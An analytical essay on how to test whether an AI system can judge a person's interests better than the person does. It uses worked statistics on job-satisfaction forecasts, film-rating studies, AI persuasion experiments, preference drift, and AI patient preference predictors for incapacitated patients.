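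A lottery can help test whether an AI judges a person's interests better than the person does. Suppose a hospital has more applicants than office posts and draws names. Before the draw, each nurse says which job would be better for her, and an AI assistant secretly does the same. Only the cases where they disagree can show which of them judges better. In those cases, the draw gives about half the nurses the job they picked and the rest the job the assistant picked. If the assistant is the better judge, the nurses who got its choice should be more satisfied on average.

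Such a test needs many people. Suppose there are 60 disagreements. Six months later, the 30 nurses in jobs the assistant chose average 65 out of 100, and the 30 in jobs they chose themselves average 61. If individual ratings typically vary by 20 points, chance alone often produces a gap of about 5 points (20 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 5.2), so a gap of 4 is weak evidence that the assistant chose better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points, the evaluator needs about 400 nurses in each group, or 800 disagreements. The lottery also biases the test against the assistant, because a nurse who misses the job she wanted may be less satisfied for that reason alone.

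Researchers have used random assignment to test AI advice, but not AI forecasts of how an individual will fare. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but their wellbeing was no better than the control group's. One short conversation may be too little to improve wellbeing in that time. People whose chatbot had information about them reported higher wellbeing than those advised by a chatbot without it, which is some evidence that personal data improves advice.

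### Two hundred people changing jobs

To illustrate the scoring, suppose 200 people are about to change jobs. Each predicts how satisfied they will be in six months, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a model with their records also predicts their satisfaction. The evaluator adds a third forecast, which gives everyone the average rating of people who changed jobs earlier.

| Forecast | Mean error after six months |
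|---|---|
| The person's own | 18 |
| The average of earlier movers | 16 |
| The model's | 15 |
| Halfway between the person's and the model's | 13 |

The model's error is 15 points and the person's is 18, an improvement of 3 points, or 17%. But anyone could have gained 2 of those 3 points by looking up the average, which contains no information about the individual. Forecasters call the improvement over a simple benchmark "skill". Measured against the average, the model's skill is 1 − 15/16, or about 6%, and the person's is 1 − 18/16, or about −13%. So the people in this example would have predicted better by using the average than by trusting their own expectations, and the model's two years of records reduced the error by one further point.

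Even the model's 1-point lead over the average may be luck. For each person, the evaluator subtracts the model's error from the average's error. If these differences typically vary by 10 points across the 200 people, the uncertainty in their mean is 10/√200 ≈ 0.7 points. The lead is only 1.4 times that, so chance could easily produce it. The model's 3-point lead over the person is more secure. If the differences between the person's error and the model's vary by 14 points, the uncertainty is about 1 point and the lead is three times as large.

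The last row of the table matters most for the claim that the model knows better. The halfway forecast has a mean error of 13. That error would be 16.5 if the person and the model always missed in the same direction, so their mistakes must often offset each other. For example, if someone predicts 80, the model predicts 55, and the actual rating is 65, they miss by 15 and 10, but the halfway forecast of 67.5 misses by only 2.5. If the errors follow bell curves centred on zero, the figures imply a correlation of only about 0.24 between the person's errors and the model's. Averaging the two predictions would stop beating the model alone if that correlation rose above 0.65.

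Mistakes can cancel for an uninteresting reason, though. If people were always too hopeful by the same amount and the model always too gloomy, averaging would help even if neither could tell one person's prospects from another's. A regression removes this possibility. The evaluator finds the numbers a, b and c that make this formula fit the later ratings as closely as possible:

*later satisfaction = a + b × (person's forecast) + c × (model's forecast)*

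Suppose the best fit is a = 10, b = 0.3 and c = 0.5. If a person predicts 80 and the model predicts 60 for her, the combined forecast is 10 + 24 + 30 = 64. The constant a absorbs any optimism or pessimism that everyone shares, along with the earlier movers' average, which is the same forecast for everyone. The coefficient b measures whether people's own forecasts reveal differences between them that the other forecasts miss. With b = 0.3, if the model gives two people the same forecast but one predicts 10 points more satisfaction for herself than the other does, she will end up 3 points more satisfied on average. Likewise, c measures whether the model's forecasts reveal differences that the other forecasts miss.

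| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| b near 0, c clearly above 0 | The model already has whatever the person's forecast could add |
| b clearly above 0, c near 0 | The person's forecast already has whatever the model could add |
| Both clearly above 0 | Each adds something, so a forecast that uses both is best |
| Both near 0 | Neither can tell the movers apart, and the average is as good a guide as any |

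Only the top row fits the strong claim that an assistant knows better. In the third row, the model may have the smaller error, but a person who ignored her own expectations would lose information. A positive b doesn't prove that she knows a different kind of fact from the model, since two imperfect thermometers in the same room also give a better reading together than either does alone. The evaluator should fit the formula on some of the 200 people and test it on the rest, because three numbers fitted to a small group can reflect chance patterns in that group.

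All 200 people changed jobs, so even perfect forecasts of their satisfaction may not show whether they should have changed. Determining that requires correctly ranking staying and changing jobs for the same person.

### How close published tests come

Chen and colleagues' study comes closest to this design. It used data from MovieLens, a non-commercial film site run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the site showed members film titles on its homepage and asked them to guess how they would rate any they hadn't seen, from half a star to five. Members ignored almost 99% of these prompts. For 551 guesses, made by 277 members, the study also had the rating the member gave after seeing the film, typically about two months later.

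The researchers compared these guesses with the site's predictions and with recommenders they trained on up to 33 million ratings. Their strongest model combined all the machine predictions with facts about the film and the member.

| Forecast | Mean error in stars | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of a member's films put in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.61 | 0.69 | 72% |
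| Strongest machine | 0.72 | 0.59 | 66% |
| The site's prediction | 0.84 | 0.34 | 56% |
| The film's average rating | 0.86 | 0.25 | 62% |

Members had lower error and higher correlation than every model. Compared with predicting the film's average rating, the best model reduced error by 16% and members reduced it by 29%. Ranking a member's own films is closer to what a person needs when choosing, and the trained models did about as well as members on that task. The gap of 5 to 8 percentage points could be due to chance, since only 77 members had given different ratings to two or more films.

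Chen and colleagues also ran the combination test. On members whose ratings had not been used in the fit, adding the member's guess to everything the strongest machine used cut the squared error by 26%. Adding the machine's information to the member's guess and stated certainty cut the error by about 7%, which could be chance. These results are close to the second row of the table of regression results. But in a simpler regression with only the guess and two machine forecasts, one recommender's forecast got as much weight as the guess, so the machine forecasts probably contain some information that the guess doesn't.

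The researchers tried to learn from each member's earlier guesses how her expectations tended to differ from the machine's, but this didn't detectably help predict her rating of another film. So a system still has to ask about each new film, even if it has asked the person about many others. The members' lead was larger for films that few people had rated. Among the third of films with the fewest ratings, members' guesses correlated at 0.65 with their later ratings, compared with 0.41 for one recommender's predictions.

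For the nurse, the study's limits matter as much as its result. MovieLens members are enthusiasts who have practised rating films for years, whereas she has changed jobs once or twice. A disappointing film also matters less than a disappointing job, because it wastes only an evening. The machines had ratings but no messages, and none was a language model. The members also lost their advantage in ordering films when at least 90 days passed between the guess and the rating. The trained recommenders then ordered 66% to 73% of pairs correctly, compared with 56% for the members, though only 27 members had enough films for that comparison.

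Outsiders sometimes predict a person's behavior more accurately than the person does. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), by the same three researchers, reviews studies in which people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, while observers who knew about the task predicted later finishing times and paid more attention to past experience. Peers also predicted exam scores more accurately than the students themselves, because they gave more weight to past results than to hopes. But outsiders can also be too optimistic. On an online prediction market where people bet on whether others would reach their self-set goals, prices overstated the success rate.

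Other recent work includes only part of the design. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used records of American children from birth to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes for them and their families when the children were 15. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and even for the most predictable ones the elaborate models were usually little better than a very simple procedure. Nobody asked the families for forecasts, and surveys several years apart may miss what daily messages would show. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a lot of data and a complicated model must beat the average.

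*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) tested how well six language models could predict people's life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, from their World Values Survey profiles. The predictions varied much less than the people's real answers. The models were predicting what people had already said about their current satisfaction, and no person made predictions to compare with theirs.

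| Study | Did people forecast for themselves? | Did a model forecast for them? | What was the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, recommenders | Film ratings, typically two months later |
| Takano and Ehring | Yes | Yes, a statistical filter | Mood, from a minute to three hours later |
| Cantrell and colleagues | No | Yes, thousands of models | Life outcomes six years later |
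| *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* | No | Yes, six language models | Answers already given in the survey |
| Luettgau and colleagues | No | No, it gave advice | Wellbeing two to three weeks after random assignment |

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the full test with a language model, or on a decision as large as changing jobs.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

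Unlike the weather, a person can hear a forecast about herself and act on it. Suppose seeing a forecast moves people's later ratings a fifth of the way towards it. Someone who would have rated her new job 60 sees a forecast of 70 and rates it 62, so the model's error falls from 10 points to 8. Across the 200 people, its mean error falls from 15 to 12, although it has learnt nothing new. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which showing people a predicted film rating moved their own ratings towards it.

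Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, showed how a prediction with no knowledge behind it can become more accurate. They adapted Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle in which participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid $1 more. In the first experiment, 41% of participants took only the second box when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, though none had, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had filled the box.

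In a later experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result each time. The system always predicted "both boxes" for some of them and "one box" for the others. The predictions were right 50.7% of the time at the start and 59.2% at the end. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Participants may have changed their choices without deferring to the machine, since anyone who kept finding the second box empty had a good reason to start taking the dollar. Either way, the predictions improved because people adjusted to them, and an evaluator who saw only the rising accuracy might conclude that the system was learning about its users.

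AI systems can change people's opinions through conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, had time to research the issues and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, AI increased charity donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, compared with people who had not heard an appeal.

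When the researchers limited the AI systems to the length and speed of human messages, the systems did no better than the debaters. Across the conditions, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. So if the nurse comes to agree with her assistant after a long exchange, that is weak evidence that the assistant was right.

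When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI systems' remaining effect is still larger than the 1 point by which the model beat the average in the job example. The comparison is rough, because an opinion about a policy is different from a feeling about one's own job, and the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade. But each participant had only a few short conversations, while the nurse may talk to her assistant every day.

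The simplest way to keep a forecast from influencing the outcome is to hide it until the outcome is in. A better way is to show the model's forecast to a random 100 of the 200 people and hide it from the other 100. If the model's mean error is 15 among people who didn't see the forecast and 12 among people who did, 15 is the fair measure of its accuracy, and the 3-point difference comes from showing the forecast. Hiding forecasts also avoids penalising an assistant for good advice. If it warns the nurse that she will be lonely in the office and she joins a choir, its forecast turns out wrong because the warning helped her.

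Asking the person for a forecast can also affect the outcome, since she may later rate the job to match what she said. Chen and colleagues checked for this using 238 cases in which members had rated a film at least a month before they said they hadn't seen it. The gap was typically about four years, and the guess could not have influenced the earlier rating. The guesses still correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, but the members no longer beat the machines, whose forecasts correlated at 0.69 to 0.73. The researchers point out that these films were older and more popular and the members were heavier users of the site, so the machines had more data. Some members may also have guessed better because they half remembered the film.

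Even if an assistant keeps its forecasts to itself, using it may change people. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Only some of the models had personal information about the user. Several changes over the five days, including in how competent and how close the AI seemed, came mostly from repeated use, whether or not the model had personal information. Comparing the nurse with a colleague who used no AI would therefore mix up the effect of daily use with the effect of the forecast. The comparison group should use the same assistant, with the forecasts about their jobs switched off.

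### When the system shapes the standard

Hiding forecasts for six months doesn't prevent slower changes in what people want. These changes are central to Brendan McCord's objection to Sunstein in the Cosmos Institute essay. A Choice Engine relies on some picture of the ideal chooser, and McCord argues that each time a person accepts a recommendation, her wants move towards that picture. Her preferences start out as her own, later recommendations partly shape them, and eventually "she wants what the Engine recommends". He calls this "constitutional drift" and says it feels to her like self-improvement.

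The nurse's earlier sum shows why this matters for a test. With equal weights it favoured the ward, and with sleep counted double it favoured the office. Suppose the assistant mentions her sleep every morning for a year, and she comes to give sleep double weight. She now agrees that she should move to the office, though the facts about the two jobs haven't changed. An evaluator who scores the assistant against her present view will conclude that the assistant was right a year ago and she was wrong.

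McCord also thinks the process reinforces itself, because the better the engine does, the more sense it makes to defer to it, and the less practice the person gets at judging for herself. The evidence he cites concerns skills, including a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments and 17% lower on exams taken without it. That supports the claim that people who rely on a system get less practice, but it doesn't show that the system's values replace theirs.

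The best reply on Sunstein's behalf is that the drift can be measured and that the engine need not supply the ideal. Before the nurse gets any advice, the evaluator asks her to write down how much sleep, company and money matter to her and what she would count as a mistake. A randomly chosen group of similar nurses does the same but gets no advice about jobs. A year later, everyone answers again. If both groups now give sleep more weight, the change probably didn't come from the assistant and may have come from a year of night shifts. If only the advised group gives sleep more weight, the evaluator has found the drift and can say how large it is.

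Drift in the nurse's priorities isn't necessarily bad for her. Friends, books and new jobs also change what people care about, and we still treat their later views as their own. She may have underrated sleep until somebody showed her the records. The evaluator can show her what she wrote at the start and the advice she received in between, and ask whether she still endorses the change. McCord would object that the system has already shaped the person who is endorsing it. So the evaluator should score the assistant twice, by her original weights and by her new ones. If the assistant judged better than she did by both, drift can't explain its success. If it did so only by the new weights, whether it knew her interests better depends on which weights should count, and that can't be determined from the scores.

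Sunstein also wants legal protection against deceptive and manipulative engines. Such laws would catch a company that pushed office jobs because employers paid it to, but they would be less likely to catch an honest assistant that kept mentioning sleep because its designers thought sleep was important.

The reply also requires people whose wants the system hasn't influenced. An evaluator can find them among nurses who start using an assistant in their thirties. But McCord worries mainly about a generation that grows up with Choice Engines. They would have no earlier answers to compare with, and there might be no group without the engine.

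## A worked case of patients who cannot speak for themselves

Suppose Rosa's father, Luis, has a stroke at 74 and can no longer speak or understand speech. A week later he develops pneumonia. An assistant can no longer shift his priorities by mentioning something every morning, so the drift that McCord describes wouldn't spoil a test. But Luis also can't make a forecast to compare with a model's. His doctors must decide whether to treat the infection, and whether to try to restart his heart if it stops. He never wrote down what he would want, and according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people don't.

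The doctors turn to Rosa as his proxy. In many countries she is supposed to give a "substituted judgment", which means deciding as he would have decided, rather than by what she would like or even what she thinks is best for him. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this into a factual question, what Luis would choose in these circumstances if he still could, and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. A model could compete with Rosa only on the factual question.

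With its five blanks filled in, the strong claim would be that a prediction program (S) knows Luis's (P) interests in life-saving treatment (D) today (T) better than he does, where his interests are whatever he would have chosen when he could last decide (K). Luis has no view on the matter today, so almost any program would meet that standard. It is more useful to compare the program with his daughter, Rosa, but showing that it knows his wishes better than she does would establish a much weaker claim.

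The choice of K also matters. What Luis would have chosen determines his interests only if some desire theory of wellbeing is true. Doctors have another standard, "best interests", under which the proxy picks whatever best promotes the patient's overall wellbeing.

### How often proxies are right

Nobody can check Rosa's answer against what Luis wants now, so researchers test proxies for people who can still speak for themselves. The researchers describe an imagined illness, ask the person which treatments he would accept, and separately ask the proxy to predict his answers. In one scenario, the person has been in a coma for a few months after a stroke, is unlikely to wake, and needs a machine to breathe. The question is whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops.

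Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of such studies. It covered 16 studies, 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, and proxies predicted the patient's wishes correctly about 68% of the time. Proxies the patient had picked did no better than the next of kin the law would have picked. Couples and families who had discussed the patient's wishes did no better either. Several studies found doctors less accurate than proxies.

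Newer figures are similar on average but vary widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71% across studies, ranging from 33% to 100%. *I Wish I Knew*, by Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), used a Swiss survey from 2019 and 2020 in which 667 people aged 50 or over predicted their partner's answers. Among them, 81.3% correctly predicted whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment if recovery was unlikely, but 41.8% didn't get even the general direction right on where their partner would like to die. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

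Of the people surveyed, 94.6% would forgo the treatment. Someone who gave that answer for every partner, without having met any of them, would have been right about 95% of the time, which is better than the 81.3%.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which 200 pairs considered an imagined stroke and four choices between a clot-dissolving drug and something else. The proxies were right 76.5% of the time. The right-hand column below and the 49% are calculated from the study's published counts.

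| The drug, or… | Proxies who were right | Always giving the patients' commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| A place in a standard trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| A place in a trial that adapts as results come in | 49% | 58% |

The kappa statistic corrects for this. It is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. In the first row, 97.5% of patients wanted the drug and 97.5% of proxies predicted that they would. If those answers were paired at random, they would still agree 0.975² + 0.025² = 95.1% of the time. The proxies' 96% is about 0.9 points above that, out of a possible 4.9, which gives a kappa of 0.18. Five of the 200 patients would have refused the drug, and the proxies identified one of them. Kappa was highest in this scenario, and in the last of the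 four it was −0.02.

The stroke study supports the claim in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that proxies are "no more reliable than chance". The 68% average doesn't settle the question, because whether 68% is better than chance depends on how lopsided the patients' answers were in each scenario.

Part of the explanation is that proxies mix in their own wishes, as did the students in Grossmann's experiment who chose for somebody else. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 37.2% of patients and 51.5% of relatives marked a longer life as a priority, while 88.1% of patients and 65.1% of relatives marked independence in daily life.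 A doctor who relied on the relatives' answers would have overestimated how many patients prioritized a longer life and underestimated how many prioritized independence, and both errors would have favored more treatment.

Some proxies don't try to predict what the patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions for someone else. Twenty-one liked the idea of software that predicts the patient's wishes. The other five said they wouldn't use it because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen. If Rosa decides this way, scoring her decisions as predictions penalizes her for failing at something she wasn't trying to do.

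### How steady the wishes are

A proxy or a program can only be as accurate as the patient is consistent, and ill people change their minds. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of various goals three times over 24 weeks. Of the 54 who rated "to extend life" every time, 33 (61%) gave a stable rating. Ratings of the other five goals, such as being comfortable, were stable for 80% to 86% of people.

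Over the same period, the share of the whole group who called a longer life important fell from 43% to 32%, then rose to 39%. The share ended close to where it began, though two in five members had changed their rating. Survey data about people like Luis may therefore stay usable for years while a record of what Luis himself said goes out of date in months.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma and colleagues for the estimate that about 30% of patients change their wishes about end-of-life care. Such figures depend on how often researchers ask. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* counts a wish as unstable if it changes even once during a study, so a study with six interviews will tend to find more instability than one with two.

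If 70% of patients give the same yes-or-no answer when asked again, and all the changes are slips like the nurse's, a program that knew every patient's settled wish would still match only about 82% of the answers. If some patients really did change their minds, the program also has to know which wish came last.

### Predicting from other people

In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule against the proxies. Surveys suggested that most Americans see permanent loss of the ability to reason, remember and communicate as no better than death, and that many want treatment if there is even a 1% chance of avoiding that loss. So the rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it gives him at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise won't.

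The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and the proxies were right in 78.4% of the same scenarios. These scenarios were easier than most in the review, which is probably why the proxies scored ten percentage points above their usual average. Many of the descriptions also gave no percentages, and the researchers judged those by whether the outlook sounded good or bad. Still, the rule uses no fact about the patient except his prognosis, and people who had known the patient for decades did no better.

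In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a formal proposal called the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, large surveys would record people's age, sex, education, religion, health, attitudes and experiences, and the treatments they would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would then match an unconscious patient to similar people and return a probability. For Luis, the result might be that 70% of men like him would refuse antibiotics in his condition. This type-level prediction is more refined than the 2007 rule's.

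In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues used data from 1,811 participants in the Swiss survey that Meier and colleagues also drew on. They trained three models to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart. One model used demographic facts, one used what a hospital record would probably contain, and one added information about the person's own preferences. The models were up to 70.6% accurate on people left out of the training data, and all three did better than the participants' partners.

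This is the only accuracy figure found for such a model from 2025 or 2026. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 63.3% of people wanted CPR. If the share was about the same among the 1,811, predicting yes for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time, and the best model was only about seven points more accurate than that.

The model's lead over partners also depends on how one counts partners who don't know, since the survey let people tick "I have no idea". In Meier and colleagues' sample, 27.3% of partners gave the wrong answer about CPR, while a model that is right 70.6% of the time is wrong 29.4% of the time. The samples differ, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but the model may have scored higher mainly because it always answered. A partner who admits that she doesn't know is arguably more useful to a doctor than a program that guesses.

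A doctor can also combine the group figure with Rosa's judgment. Suppose 63 in 100 men like Luis would want CPR, and that proxies are right 70% of the time whichever answer is true. Rosa says he wouldn't want it. Among 100 such men, proxies would say this correctly of about 26 and wrongly of about 19, so she has a 58% chance of being right. If 80 in 100 men like him would want CPR, she would have only a 37% chance of being right. In both cases her statement makes it more likely that Luis wouldn't want CPR, but in the second he probably still would.

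### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a "Personalized Patient Preference Predictor" (P4), an existing language model trained further on one person's emails, posts, health records and answers to questionnaires or interviews to imitate that person's values. It could also give reasons for its predictions. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the program cites a 1990 email from John, who wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father had been.

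| Predictor | What goes in | What comes out | Test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2007 rule | The patient's outlook after treatment | Yes or no | 78.5% right, level with proxies |
| Rid and Wendler's | Survey answers from many people, plus the patient's own characteristics | A probability for each treatment | Partial versions only |
| Starke and colleagues' | Demographic facts, hospital data or stated attitudes | Whether the person wants CPR | Up to 70.6% right, ahead of partners |
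| Earp and colleagues' | The patient's own writing and records | A predicted choice, possibly with reasons | No finished prototype |

Earp and colleagues treat the Swiss result as encouraging for their proposal, though it came from survey variables and a different method. They also rely on the 85% figure from the simulations of a thousand Americans, but that figure was for attitudes, not medical choices. It is still unclear whether a person's writing reveals their treatment wishes. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that knowing a patient's life story wasn't enough to predict those wishes, although the study didn't involve a language model.

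No hospital appears to use any of these programs. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) note that none had reached clinics 18 years after the first proposal. They blame the design, which imitates advance directives, the documents in which people set out their wishes beforehand. The programs therefore produce a few general preferences, but an intensive-care doctor needs an answer about a particular patient that day. A doctor who knows whether Luis would want CPR may still not know whether he would accept three days on a breathing machine to recover from pneumonia.

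### Objections to the predictors

Critics object that statistics about other people aren't the patient's reasons. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that treatment decisions should reflect the individual's own values, not correlations with race, age or income. This objection is mostly about respect, and a program could be right about Luis even if using it failed to respect him. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether Grandpa wants treatment in a given condition helps even if nobody understands why.

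That seems right for the standard cases, but reasons matter when the case is unusual. Suppose Luis always said he would refuse a breathing machine, and his reason was that his wife spent her last four months on one. Knowing that 80% of similar men refuse the machine doesn't help a doctor judge whether he would accept it for three days. His reason suggests that he might. Rosa probably knows the reason, and one of his emails may mention it.

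Starke and Ralf Jox, who helped to build the Swiss model, doubt that a personalised language model would retain such details. It might default to the most common view in its original training data and miss a patient who thinks the opposite. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem, since developers can choose how much weight to give the personal data. The test suggested for the nurse's unusual answers would also detect this failure, if the evaluator ran it on patients like the five who refused the drug in the stroke study.

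A harder problem is that every accuracy figure in this field measures predictions against the answers of people imagining an illness, many of whom know little about the treatment. In *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences to be resuscitated*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 or over. Of these, 65.2% wanted CPR, but only 9.3% correctly judged how likely a 70-year-old is to survive it outside a hospital, and those who overestimated the chances were more likely to want it. A program trained on such answers learns preferences that are partly based on mistaken beliefs.

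Earp and colleagues suggest a better test, in which researchers ask people about their preferences shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes a project of this kind at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, where a researcher, Ahmad, plans to test models on patient data. He hopes eventually to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as proxies already do. He can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and can say whether it was right.

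Patients who recover are a misleading sample. Suppose 100 patients lose capacity, 60 of whom would have wanted treatment. If doctors mostly guess patients' wishes correctly, perhaps 50 of those 60 recover and can be asked, but only 5 of the other 40 do. Then 50 of the 55 recovered patients, or 91%, wanted treatment. A program that always recommended treatment would be right about 91% of the recovered patients but only 60% of the original 100. Recovered patients may also have changed their views because of the illness, or because they are glad to be alive.

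Hospital records don't solve this. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on past orders would learn what doctors write down, which often differs from what patients say they want.

Ferrario and his co-authors recommended predictors partly because proxies see the patient through their own biases. In *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023), Segers points out that this reopens the question of overruling patients' considered wishes, possibly even those of patients who can still speak, though Segers doesn't recommend it. People have biases about themselves too, so if bias disqualifies Rosa's report, it might seem to disqualify Luis's.

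None of this evidence shows that an algorithm could know a person's interests better than the person does. Like the personality studies, these studies measure accuracy against the person's own answers. To show that an algorithm knew better, researchers would need a different criterion, such as what people say about CPR after learning the survival rates. If a program predicted those informed answers more accurately than the people's earlier answers did, it would have some claim to know their informed preferences better than they did at first, though they might have matched its accuracy by reading a leaflet.

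### What he wanted then and what is good for him now

An AI that perfectly predicted what a patient used to want could still be wrong about what is good for the patient now. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin and the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed about such a case in the 1990s. Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described a few years earlier. She read mysteries without following them, painted much the same picture again and again, loved peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches, and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if, while she was well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness once she had dementia.

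Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, in having one's life as a whole go well by one's own convictions. A person might have a critical interest in being independent or in being remembered in a certain way. Dworkin thinks Margo keeps her critical interests though she can no longer think about them, and that the earlier document should prevail even over her present enjoyment.

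Dresser replied in 1995 that few people have such a definite view of their lives as a whole. People who write advance directives usually know little about what dementia will be like for them, and Margo can no longer revise hers in light of experience. Dresser also asks whether someone whose memory and personality have changed so much is still the person who signed. She would give much more weight to Margo's present interests, including her enjoyment of her sandwiches. Agnieszka Jaworska later argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not just enjoy them, so Margo may still have convictions that others could discover.

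Dworkin concedes that if we respect people's choices because they are the best judges of their own interests, we have little reason to follow Margo's document, because she wrote it about a condition she had never been in. He therefore defends it on the ground that people are entitled to shape their lives, which is a claim about authority rather than about who knows best. The document is weak evidence of what is good for Margo today unless critical interests are part of her good.

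The two views call for different evidence. If critical interests count, a program trained on 40 years of Margo's letters might be a better guide than a nurse who met her last month. If her current experiences matter instead, the letters are nearly useless, and the nurse can see whether she eats, sleeps and smiles. Earp and colleagues accept that an incapacitated patient's present attitudes may be clues to earlier wishes or may matter in their own right, but they designed their predictor to infer the earlier wishes.

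An evaluator should therefore score a predictor for such patients on two criteria and report the scores separately. The first is what the patient said while still able to decide, and the second is how the patient fares now, which carers can rate every day without knowing what the program predicted. Suppose Luis recovers from the pneumonia but develops dementia. The program might correctly estimate that at 60 he would have chosen to refuse antibiotics if he ever had dementia, while Rosa, who feeds him every evening and hears him hum along to the radio, correctly judges that he is enjoying his life.
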